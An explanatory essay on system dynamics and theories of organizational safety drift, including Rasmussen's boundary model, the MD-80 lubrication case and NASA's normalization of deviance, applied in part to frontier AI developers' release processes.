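# System dynamics models of safety erosion under rapid iteration

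## How system dynamics describes an organization

System dynamics is a method for modelling how an organization changes over time. The modeller describes the organization as quantities that accumulate and drain, links them through feedback and delays, and simulates what happens month by month. *The Delft Method for System Dynamics* (Auping, d'Hont and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who built it in the 1960s from control engineering, cybernetics and the theory of organizations. The first applications were mostly industrial, and later ones included cities and the world economy.

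Safety researchers adopted system dynamics because organizations that handle hazards, such as chemical plants and space agencies, often become less safe slowly, through decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. This gradual movement, called drift, brings an organization closer to the safety boundary, the limit beyond which normal work leads to an accident. The remaining distance is the safety margin. Usually nobody knows where the boundary lies until someone has crossed it, so a shrinking margin can look the same as a stable one from the inside. Companies that develop AI models may also drift, since they compete on speed and release models in quick succession, but they may also be learning from each release. Distinguishing drift from learning requires a way to describe what builds up between releases, and how fast.

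Before a release, an AI developer tests what the model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold. It compares the results with its published safety framework, and managers then decide whether to release the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares frameworks from companies including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and lists elements they share, including conditions for halting deployment and capability thresholds that require new protections.

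But developers use models inside the company before the public does, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Some of the internal work is building the next model. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that in late 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

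### Stocks and flows

All this testing produces findings: a safeguard that a tester got around, say, or a behaviour nobody can explain. Suppose the safety team at such a company has 100 findings on its list that it has not yet resolved. Forty more arrive each month, and the team resolves forty. (These are illustrative numbers, as are the others in this example.)

The list is the team's safety backlog, and in the language of system dynamics it is a stock, an accumulated quantity. The arrivals and the resolutions are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and drains. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, puts the difference this way: flows represent activity, and stocks represent the state of the system. One equation connects them:

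change in backlog = findings arriving − findings resolved

The backlog at any later date is today's backlog plus the sum of these changes. Auping and colleagues write this as an integral, *S*(*t*) = *S*(*t*₀) + ∫ (*f* − *g*) d*t*, where *S* is the stock, *f* the inflow and *g* the outflow.

If 40 findings arrive and 40 are resolved each month, a backlog of 100 stays constant and a new finding waits two and a half months. If arrivals rise to 45 while the team still resolves 40, the backlog grows by five a month. After a year it reaches 160, and the wait is four months. If arrivals then drop to 42, a monthly report would show fewer new problems even though the backlog is still growing by two a month.

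People often misjudge how a stock changes in response to its flows. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, describes giving 172 people at MIT's business school a graph of the numbers entering and leaving a department store over half an hour. Ninety-four percent could identify when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 42 percent could identify when the store was fullest, which is where the two curves cross. On a similar task with a bathtub, 36 percent drew the water level correctly, and many of the rest drew a level that copied the shape of the flow. A management team could easily make the same mistake with a dashboard that plots new findings but not open ones.

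### Feedback and delay

So far the flows have been fixed, but in a real organization they depend on the stock. System dynamicists call this dependence feedback. When the backlog grows, a manager may move engineers onto it, so that more findings are resolved and the backlog shrinks. This is a balancing loop, a circle of causes in which a change counteracts itself. But it also takes time to sort a long backlog, re-test old findings against the current model and explain to other teams why an item is still open. That leaves less time for resolving findings, so the backlog grows further. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change amplifies itself. *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) attributes every pattern of change in a system to the interaction of these two types of loop.

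Balancing loops often overcorrect when they contain a delay. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, give the example of a helmsman in a narrow channel. When the ship veers to one side, he turns the rudder, but the ship's inertia delays its response. He mistakes the delay for no response and turns harder, so the ship eventually swings toward the opposite bank.

The safety team can do the same thing. Suppose the backlog is 160, arrivals are back to 40 a month, and the manager wants to return to 100. She follows a sensible rule: each month, she staffs the team to resolve that month's arrivals plus half of the excess over 100. If the new staffing takes effect at once, the backlog settles smoothly. If engineers need two months to finish their old work and learn the new, the same rule gives a very different result.

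| Month | Backlog if staffing works at once | Backlog if staffing takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 115 | 160 |
| 4 | 104 | 100 |
| 6 | 101 | 55 |
| 8 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 | 100 | 115 |
| 12 | 100 | 134 |

For the first two months nothing improves, so the manager keeps ordering extra staff. By month four the backlog has reached the target, but the extra staff she ordered in months two and three have yet to take effect. When they do, the backlog falls to 55. She sees a team with too little to do and moves people elsewhere. That decision also takes two months to take effect, and by month twelve the backlog is back at 134. No outside event caused this second peak, but someone who looked for a cause in month eleven or twelve would probably still think they had found one.

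Knowing about the delay doesn't reliably help. Sterman cites research in which people commonly ignored delays even after the experimenters told them about the delays. In the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain with rules that players learn in fifteen minutes, average costs are ten times the optimum.

The most important delay in safety work is the feedback delay, the time between a decision and when its effect on safety becomes visible. Unlike a backlog, the safety margin is mostly not something a manager can count each week.

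The rule also shows why a model needs nonlinear effects, which are not proportional to their causes. If the manager ordered the whole excess cleared each month instead of half, the arithmetic with a two-month delay would give a backlog of minus 20 by month five. A real team would run out of findings before then, so a usable model needs a floor at zero. As Sterman notes, pressure from a boss raises effort until the goal looks impossible, and then people give up or leave to work for someone else. A model that assumed twice the pressure gives twice the output would miss that change.

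### From diagram to simulation

A modeller usually starts by drawing the loops. Each arrow in a causal loop diagram runs from a cause to an effect, and is marked plus if the two move in the same direction or minus if they move in opposite directions. A loop is balancing if the product of its signs is negative and reinforcing if the product is positive. In the manager's loop, a larger backlog brings more engineers (plus), more engineers resolve more findings (plus), and more resolved findings mean a smaller backlog (minus). The product is negative, so the loop is balancing. In the sorting loop, a larger backlog takes more sorting time (plus), more sorting leaves less time for resolving (minus), and less resolving means a larger backlog (minus). The product is positive, so the loop is reinforcing.

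Which loop dominates depends on the parameters, the constants that fix how strong each influence is, so the diagram alone can't show it. Suppose there is no delay and each finding above 100 takes up enough sorting time to reduce the team's output by a tenth of a resolution per month. If the manager can add enough staff to clear half of the excess each month, the excess shrinks by 40 percent a month, and a backlog of 160 falls to about 103 in half a year. If she can add only enough staff to clear a twentieth of it, the excess grows by 5 percent a month and doubles in a little over fourteen months. The diagram has the same arrows and signs in both cases.

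A simulation therefore needs equations and parameter values, while a diagram needs only the direction of each effect. Sterman uses the spread of a new computer as an example. He draws the loops, marks the stocks (people who have adopted the product and people who might), writes an equation for each flow, estimates the parameters, runs the model and compares the result with sales data. At first, word of mouth dominates and adoption grows exponentially. Later, fewer potential buyers remain and the balancing loop dominates. The table above is a small simulation of the same kind, calculated one month at a time. Modelling software does this with thousands of variables and much shorter time steps.

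A simulation's precise output can mislead, because a guessed parameter produces as smooth a curve as a measured one. Sterman allows parameters to come from expert opinion as well as from statistics or market research. He also says flatly that simulations are not tools for predicting the future, and treats them as places to try out decisions. A well-drawn set of feedback loops therefore doesn't show whether the models can be calibrated to AI releases.

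### Chains of events and gradual loss

The more familiar way to explain an accident is as a chain of events, in which a part fails, then a person makes a mistake, then a tank bursts. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) accepts that such chains work well for failures of physical components and for fairly simple systems. But she objects that the investigator has to choose where the chain begins and what connects its links, and the method gives no rule for either choice. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot trying to select the Rozo beacon typed "R", the symbol for a different beacon, into the flight computer. The events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, from a crew that skipped a check to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each one fully accounts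 for the sequence.

Leveson's main case is Bhopal, where a Union Carbide plant in India released methyl isocyanate gas in December 1984 and killed at least 2,000 people. The trigger was a small omission by a maintenance worker, who left out a slip disk, a plate meant to seal off the pipe, during a pipe-washing operation. But over the preceding years the company and its Indian subsidiary had cut costs by eliminating refrigeration, putting off maintenance, reducing the workforce and changing the rules for replacing workers on a shift. These changes gradually removed the safety margin, though no one had decided to give it up. Leveson concludes that if the disk had been in place, something else would have set off an accident.

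That conclusion is plausible but hard to check on a single plant. A similar leak had occurred there a year earlier without catastrophic consequences, which suggests that triggers were not rare and did not have to end in disaster. Leveson's wider claim, that most accidents in complex systems follow this pattern, is open to a more serious doubt, because the cases come to attention only after an accident. Plants that made similar cuts and never had an accident don't get an inquiry, and some of those cuts may have removed precautions that were unnecessary.

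Even with that doubt, there is still a case for modeling an organization over time, because the case rests on what an investigator could see in principle. The safety margin behaves like a stock. Each cut drains it a little and each repair or new safeguard adds a little back, so an inspector who examines one decision, or visits on one day, cannot tell whether it is rising or falling. Reinforcing loops make the trend even harder to detect because, as Marais and Leveson point out, exponential growth is slow at first and may pass unnoticed until it is too late to control. In the understaffed version of the example, the excess of 60 findings grows by just three in the first month, which is easy to overlook. After four years, if nothing else changes, the backlog is above 700 and the team that used to resolve forty findings a month resolves about nine. When something goes wrong, a chain-of-events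 account would begin with the one finding that somebody failed to read and leave out the growth of the backlog.

Before building a model, the modeller has to decide what it should explain. This is called the reference mode, the pattern over time that the model must reproduce, usually drawn as a graph of one or two variables. It need not be an exact history. Saeed (1998), in *Defining a problem or constructing a reference mode*, warns that starting from a complicated historical path tends to produce a complicated model that may track the past without giving any insight into it. The help pages for the modelling program Vensim similarly advise aiming for the simplest sensible structure whose behaviour qualitatively resembles the reference mode.

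In the natural reference mode for drift, the safety margin falls slowly for years while the number of accidents stays near zero and then jumps. An organization that is learning also has almost no accidents, but its margin is steady or growing. Accident counts therefore can't distinguish drift from learning before the jump, so the modeller also needs a curve for something closer to the margin.

The backlog of unresolved findings is an obvious candidate for an indicator of erosion, but it has to be read alongside the rates at which findings are added and resolved. A growing backlog is a sign of erosion if the team is resolving fewer findings, but it may be a sign of learning if better tests are turning up more problems, at least as long as someone eventually fixes them.

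## Rasmussen's model of drift towards the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, drew the best-known picture of drift. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on court reports from several disasters, among them the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge and the Chernobyl reactor. He concluded that these accidents did not come from unrelated failures that happened to coincide. The organizations had moved systematically towards an accident while they tried to cut costs under competition. (Chernobyl, a state reactor in the Soviet Union, fits the part about competition badly.)

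Rasmussen's explanation starts from the freedom people have at work. Whoever writes a rule usually has one task in mind, but the person following it has several to do at once, so nobody normally follows the rules to the letter. Civil servants can even go on strike by following them exactly. People fill in what the rules leave open by trying things out, and they keep whatever saves time, effort or money.

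### The operating point and its three boundaries

Rasmussen's model represents each way an organization could do its work as a point in a space. The operating point represents how the organization works today. Three boundaries surround that point. The organization runs out of money if it crosses the boundary of economic failure, and its staff cannot or will not keep up if it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload. The third is the safety boundary, which Rasmussen calls the boundary of functionally acceptable performance.

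Two steady pressures, which Rasmussen calls gradients, act on the operating point. Managers push for efficiency, which moves it away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures therefore tend to move it towards the safety boundary.

The point doesn't travel in a straight line, because local conditions change from day to day and people adjust. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. He gives no numbers, so those in this section's examples are illustrative. Suppose an organization starts 100 units from the safety boundary and moves five units each week, and 55 of every 100 moves are towards the boundary and the rest are away from it. On average it gets half a unit closer each week and reaches the boundary after about 200 weeks. But after one month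 the pressure has moved it only two units, while chance has typically moved it ten in one direction or the other. After a year, about one in five such organizations would be further from the boundary than when they started. The effect of the pressure takes about two years to match the typical effect of chance, so a manager who compares one quarter with the next would mostly see random variation.

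### Why nobody notices a lapsed defence

Hazardous plants rely on defence in depth: several independent protections, any one of which should stop an accident. Rasmussen objects that breaching one protection has no visible effect as long as the others hold, so someone who skips a check saves time and sees no bad result. He argues that under cost pressure the defences are likely to decay together.

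Suppose a plant has three defences, and each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If two defences have lapsed completely, an accident follows one in every hundred dangerous situations. With fifty dangerous situations a year, the plant still has a 60 percent chance of getting through the year without an accident, even though each situation is ten thousand times more likely to cause one than its designers intended.

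Adding another defence may not help much. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives the example of a radiation oncology clinic where a second physicist checks each treatment plan. If the clinic is too busy, both physicists may be short of time and miss the same item.

The safe limit for one person also depends on what others have done. Before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Operations managers had also transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the docking procedure was different, and put the crew under time pressure. No department could see how its own decision combined with those of the others.

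Rasmussen drew an earlier version of the diagram for this situation, with two safety boundaries. An action inside the inner boundary is safe whatever anyone else does, while an action between the two is safe only if nobody else is there at the same time. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, illustrates this with an offshore platform. One crew opens a valve to drain liquid from the flare system, which burns off gas. A second crew elsewhere then cannot safely release gas into the flare, though it normally could.

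### The boundary people work to

Since people can't see the real safety boundary, they rely on a perceived one. Rasmussen draws the perceived boundary inside the real one and calls the gap the error margin. Safety campaigns can hold the perceived boundary in place by countering the pressures to reduce cost and effort.

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) call the limit of what an organization currently accepts the marginal boundary. Deliberately crossing it violates the organization's social norms, and a crossing without an accident is usually called a near miss. After a painful and well-publicized accident, the organization tends to pull the boundary inwards in one step. During long quiet periods, people try working a little beyond it, nothing happens, and the boundary creeps outwards.

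The safety margin can therefore shrink while everyone respects the accepted limit. Suppose the limit lies 40 units inside the real boundary and the organization works 50 units inside. After some years without an accident, the limit has gradually moved to 10 units inside, and the organization now works 20 units inside. The safety margin has fallen from 50 units to 20, but the distance people can judge, between their work and the accepted limit, is still 10.

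### Going solid

In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen also described how the operating point moves. They call a system stable when these movements are small and, over time, random. A stable system can therefore work close to the boundary, while a system that makes large shifts can be dangerous even far from it, because a single shift may carry it across.

Without any pressure, each weekly move in the earlier example would be as likely to be away from the boundary as towards it. An organization that starts 100 units away would then have less than a 1 percent chance of crossing the boundary within a year if it moved five units a week, and about a 50 percent chance if it moved twenty.

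Movements can become large when an organization loses its buffers. Nuclear engineers say that a boiler "goes solid" when it fills completely with liquid, which suddenly changes how it behaves and makes it hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen saw something similar in hospitals. At one large American hospital, a patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One recovery bed held a patient who should have been in intensive care, but the intensive care bed held someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed held a man who was ready to go home, but the relative driving him was late.

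In a hospital with spare beds, each unit absorbs its own delays, but this one stayed solid for about five weeks. Staff in a solid hospital prolong the shortage by doing what makes sense for their own unit, such as keeping a patient in intensive care a little longer to save the bed for the next operation. Cook and Rasmussen add that going solid can improve a hospital's finances, since it spreads fixed costs over more patients. Management may then have little reason to end it.

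### Turner, Snook and Dekker

Other researchers have described gradual movement towards disaster, and people often treat their theories as interchangeable. They differ about what moves, and why.

The oldest theory, which is about beliefs, comes from *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976). Turner examined public inquiries into three British disasters and later extended the work to 84 accident reports. He divided a disaster into six stages: a normal starting point, an incubation period, a precipitating event, the onset of harm, rescue, and an adjustment of beliefs. During incubation, events that contradict the organization's beliefs about its hazards pile up, and people miss or misread them. In Turner's theory, rigid beliefs, ignored complaints from outsiders and information scattered between departments are enough for this to happen, even without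 cost pressure.

In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook, a US Army officer, attributed the shootdown to what he called practical drift, in which practice slowly diverges from written procedure. He described a cycle that begins when planners write rules for moments when units depend closely on one another. Most of the time they don't, so the rules seem excessive and each unit develops its own habits. When the units suddenly depend on one another again, their habits are no longer compatible. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, attributed the same shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the military hierarchy.

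The standard example of drift without any broken rule is the Alaska Airlines MD-80 that crashed off California in 2000. Dekker traces the case back to the 1960s in *Why we need new accident models*. A long screw turning inside a nut tilts the MD-80's horizontal tail. Without grease, the nut's thread wears away, and if the thread fails, the pilots lose control. The airline lengthened the time between lubrications in steps.

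| Year | What set the interval | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's recommendation | 300–350 |
| 1985 | Every second "B check", a routine inspection | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks became less frequent | 1,000 |
| 1991 | Every eighth "A check", a shorter inspection, now less frequent | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks became less frequent again | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

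After 1985 no single step lengthened the interval by more than 60 percent, but by 1996 it was about eight times the original recommendation. Dekker says no one broke a rule. He blames an imbalance in feedback, in which the airline could immediately measure the time and money it saved but could not easily measure how much safety it gave up.

However, the screw that investigators recovered showed no evidence of adequate lubrication at the last scheduled date, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A missed job is an ordinary maintenance failure, but the drift explains why this one mattered so much. On the original schedule, missing one job would have left the screw dry for only about 600 to 700 hours.

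The four theories explain the collision at Åsta, on Norway's Røros line, on 4 January 2000 differently. The line lacked automatic train control, which would probably have stopped one of the two trains. Under the railway's own policy, every line with remotely controlled signals should have had it by 1995. In 1997 the railway had also dropped a rule that both the conductor and the driver must check the signal before a train left a station.

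SINTEF first interprets the case using Turner's work. The traffic safety manager had warned about the missing equipment at two top management meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997, but the managing director later could not remember receiving the memo. On this reading, the information existed but did not reach the decision-makers. SINTEF then applies Rasmussen's model and finds that the equipment had to compete with preparations for the 1994 winter games, a new airport railway and high-speed trains.

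Snook's theory fits less well. The railway had changed the written procedure, so the missing second check was not a local habit. Dekker's theory fits the delays, since the first postponement was for only one year. But the railway inspectorate had refused to accept the new departure procedure, and the missing equipment breached company policy, so this wasn't drift with everyone's approval.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Better reporting would not have paid for the equipment, and the directors might have spent a larger budget elsewhere if they already thought the line was safe. The repeated warnings support Turner on at least one point, since someone had seen the danger and said so.

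### The argument for migration

Rasmussen's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are always under pressure to reduce cost and effort.
2. They can't see where the safety boundary lies.
3. Whatever pushes back is weaker, or doesn't last.
4. So the organization will probably migrate towards the boundary.

Rasmussen concludes that drift towards the safety boundary is "very likely", but he gives no rate, so an organization might reach the boundary in two years or in two hundred.

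Constant pressure is a fair description of ferry companies and hospitals, but a less convincing one of the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which SINTEF notes had abundant resources and no competitive market. Cost can also encourage caution. Rasmussen points out that stopping a process plant is expensive, so its operators take great care to avoid the errors and small faults that would trigger a shutdown.

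The evidence that people can't see the safety boundary is stronger for those who do the work than for the managers who fund it. SINTEF cites a study of 57 accidents at sea in which Wagenaar and Groeneweg asked whether the captain had knowingly chosen a dangerous course when a safer one was available. They found only one such case. In about half of the accidents, the captain either had no information about the danger or did not recognize the situation as a problem. But managers ashore, unlike captains, don't share the crew's danger. Before the Zeebrugge disaster, the ferry company's managers had been told about the risk of sailing with the bow doors open, and a sister ship had already done so, but they turned down several requests for an alarm that would warn the bridge if the doors were open.

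Rapid change in technology makes the boundary harder to see. Rasmussen blames some shipping accidents on designers and shipyards that relied on established practice while ships were changing quickly, and he thinks captains could not learn fast enough from experience. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months may have the same difficulty, since each model can have abilities that the last one lacked.

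Rasmussen thinks that safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He also cites studies in which people used up a new safety margin, such as drivers who compensated for the added protection of anti-lock brakes. Success weakened the pressure for safety at the Norwegian railway, where a favourable long-term trend in fatal accidents, with two very good years in 1996 and 1997, convinced top management that it could concentrate on punctuality and new services.

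Counter-pressure can last if it is part of the daily work. SINTEF describes a study by Bourrier of maintenance at French and American nuclear plants. In one French plant, workers could not reach the people who had authority to revise procedures, so they made small unreported adjustments and kept their own tolerances in private notebooks. At the two American plants, workers followed procedures strictly and took every problem to someone who could revise them. Diablo Canyon had engineers available to the maintenance staff, and North Anna gave its foremen the authority and time to make revisions. Diablo Canyon's staffing made it very expensive to run, but both American plants were available to produce power more of the time than the French one, so following the rules did not necessarily reduce output. The study is good evidence that practice need not drift from procedure, but it isn't direct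 evidence about accidents, which Bourrier did not compare.

### Three objections

The axes of Rasmussen's diagram have no units, so it can't show that a hospital is 30 units from the boundary or that it moved two units last month. Two investigators could place the same organization at different points and have no way to settle who is right. The number of boundaries is also a choice. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts Rasmussen with David Woods, another safety researcher, who describes an envelope with several edges and says crossing any of them can lead to an accident.

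This criticism of the general diagram is correct. Rasmussen would answer that the diagram isn't meant for measurement, since he insists that researchers must study each type of hazard separately. A particular hazard may well have units. Wear in the thread of the MD-80's nut, for example, was measured by the play between nut and screw, in thousandths of an inch, with a limit of 40. But someone has to find the right quantity for each hazard. Morrison and Wears have simulated the model, and other researchers have tried to measure drift in software.

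**Drift is hard to see except in hindsight.** Grøtan, in *The Stratified And Dialectical Anatomy Of Organizational Resilience*, calls practical drift a powerful metaphor for explaining failure afterwards, but says it is very hard to spot as it happens. SINTEF raises the same problem with Turner's "decoys", the lesser dangers that distract people from the real one, asking how anyone could tell them apart before the accident. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge they did not have. The retrospective *Barry Turner* also quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow's point that investigations examine only systems that failed, which was also a problem with Leveson's cases.

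Hindsight also makes the theory hard to disprove. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that a major accident can contradict people's assumptions about safety until someone explains it with an existing theory. Drift is an especially easy explanation to apply because almost any organization has cut something in the years before an accident.

The most serious objection is that longer maintenance intervals may reflect learning rather than drift. Airlines may lengthen them because experience shows that parts last longer than the designers expected, and the table of lubrication intervals would look the same in either case. The difference is whether the airline measured wear before each extension and found it low.

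Alaska Airlines had that measurement but did little with it. In response to reports of unexpected wear, the manufacturer had recommended measuring the play every 3,600 hours. By 1996 the airline had lengthened its interval between checks from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Nobody required technicians to record the results. In 1997 the play on the aircraft that later crashed was exactly at the limit. After a second, more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the parts.

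An auditor in 1997 could have found all of this. She could not have predicted an accident in 2000, but she could have said that the airline was extending both intervals without tracking wear to justify the extensions. The hindsight objection therefore defeats a drift theory that relies only on a list of past cuts, but it is much weaker when someone can check, at the time, whether evidence about the safety margin supported each change.

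**Many organizations under pressure stay safe.** Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, found that they have very few serious accidents even though their work is demanding. Cook and Rasmussen's explanation is that these organizations keep their accepted limit fairly fixed, restrict how far the operating point moves, and share an accurate idea of where that point is.

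A clean record can also mislead. The US nuclear forces had an excellent public safety record, but when Scott Sagan examined their operations during the Cuban missile crisis, he found several serious incidents. The plant with two lapsed defences would also have a good record most years. But if a good record can hide eroded defences, the theory is compatible with both accidents and their absence. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure safety margins over time in organizations that face similar pressure but resist it in different ways. Among the cases here, Bourrier's study of plants comes closest to this, but she examined how the plants worked and did not measure their margins.

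### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen did not think migration was inevitable. He wanted organizations to identify the safety boundary, make it visible to the people who work near it, and give them the chance to learn how to cope there, rather than add more rules. He expected this to improve efficiency as well, because people who know where the limit is can work fairly close to it. A large margin that nobody has explained is likely to shrink under pressure.

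In Rasmussen's account of adaptation, people use up any margin they are given, so a visible boundary may simply bring them closer to it. He accepts this and concludes that safety depends on how well they can recover. A new design meant as an improvement can leave the system less safe than before if it makes the loss of control more abrupt. He therefore pairs visibility with practice in recovering. SINTEF adds that people get used to warnings, so a system that gives too many may not make the boundary visible.

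The remedy also requires someone to find the boundary. Rasmussen thought engineers could do this for nuclear and chemical plants, where they can analyse in advance how an accident would unfold and then check during operation whether the assumptions behind the analysis still hold. For less structured work, finding the boundary was still a research problem in 1997. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen reported that little or no work had been done on tracking where a system's operating point was or how it moved.

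## Normalization of deviance

Cook and Rasmussen noticed that an organization's accepted limit gradually moves outwards during quiet periods. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened twice at NASA, which lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. She named the process normalization of deviance in her 1996 book about Challenger.

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, add that each accepted departure becomes the new normal from which the next one starts. The term applies only if people recognized a standard at the outset and changed their minds because no harm occurred. It excludes cases where a good experiment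 changed their minds, since that is learning.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each shuttle took off with two booster rockets built in segments. At each joint, two rubber rings called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup for the first. NASA rated the seals "Criticality 1", meaning that a failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill someone. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings.

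O-ring erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. For years afterward, engineers would find damage on a recovered booster, officially record it as a possible danger, study it and officially accept the risk, and NASA would launch again. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, published the erosion measurements in 1986. An undamaged O-ring was 0.28 inch thick.

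| Flight | What engineers found | Why NASA flew again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | One primary ring had lost 0.053 inch | Engineers blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring, and worked on how to apply it |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | They calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inch, and a test ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the primary ring in two joints, after the coldest launch so far | Such cold seemed unlikely to return, and the backup rings had held |
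| April 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inch, and its backup 0.032 inch | They concluded that the leak check had missed a faulty ring, and relied on a higher test pressure |

Each reason was sensible enough for an engineer to offer in good faith. But each time, NASA compared the damage with what it had accepted before, and no longer with the original standard of no erosion.

Vaughan explains why the warnings together didn't cause alarm. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur, as with the cold in January 1985. Eventually the warnings became routine, as erosion occurred so often that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. After the accident, a booster manager said that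 NASA had accepted and expected erosion, so it was "no longer considered an anomaly".

On the evening before Challenger's last flight, the forecast was about −1°C. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that the rings would not seal in the cold. They had too little data to show how the rings behaved below 12°C, and the managers treated that gap as a reason to go ahead. Engineers now had to show that a flight was unsafe, whereas in earlier years they had needed to show that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

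### Deliberate rule-breaking

After the accident, many people assumed that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to protect the schedule. Researchers call this the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers weigh the gains from breaking a safety rule against the costs and then break it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's concept to AI developers, contrasts this model with normalization of deviance. Amoral calculators know they are taking a forbidden risk, whereas people who have normalized a deviation believe the risk is acceptable.

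Vaughan's evidence for the second explanation is that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion. Before each launch, the project engineers took their findings through a four-level review that was adversarial and open to all. The reviewers accepted the findings because they depended on the same engineers for their information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, since the organization's structure obscured how serious the problem was even though no individual concealed it. NASA also stopped flights for dangers it recognized, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. A management that was simply willing to gamble would probably have flown anyway.

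Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan as saying that engineers and managers together developed a view of the situation that let them carry on as if nothing was wrong. She says the attention to managers and broken rules hid this more important point. Her explanation fits the years from 1981 to 1985 better than the final evening, when engineers saw a danger but lost the argument.

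How an accident is explained affects the remedy. NASA transferred the managers responsible for the flawed decisions or let them retire early, and then lost Columbia in much the same way. When Vaughan later briefed NASA administrators on the causes of the Columbia accident, two of them asked her why replacing individual engineers wasn't the solution.

### What 24 safe flights can show

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. This was weak evidence of safety, but many people at NASA took it as strong.

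Suppose each flight has the same chance *p* of destroying the shuttle, whatever happened on the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. If *p* were large, such a run would be surprising. By the usual convention, a value of *p* is too large to believe once it gives the run less than a 5 percent chance, so the upper bound comes from

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

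The record was therefore consistent with a risk of up to 11.7 percent per flight, or about one loss in every nine flights. The true risk was probably much lower, but the flights alone could not show that.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also cited a safety officer's count that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature rockets, leaving out early design errors, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100.

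The flight record was weak evidence for either estimate over the other. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 percent if the engineers were right and 99.98 percent if the managers were right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in the managers' estimate after those flights.

NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to bring the upper bound below 1 percent, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of safe flights, so NASA would have needed about 300,000 to support the managers' figure. It eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer than the managers'.

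Even 299 flights would count as evidence only if conditions stayed the same. Flights in mild weather are weak evidence of how a launch will go in freezing weather, as is a clean record with one design of how the next will perform.

The condition of the rings was more informative than the number of lost shuttles, which stayed at zero. According to Sedlar and colleagues, engineers had found erosion on the primary rings in 14 of the 24 flights, including nine of the last ten. The rate had therefore risen from 36 percent in the first fourteen flights to 90 percent in the last ten. If erosion had occurred at random, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance of at least nine of the fourteen cases falling in the last ten flights.

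### Experiments on near misses

A flight that returns with a damaged seal is a near miss, an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat such events as warnings. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar after a success and a near miss, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure.

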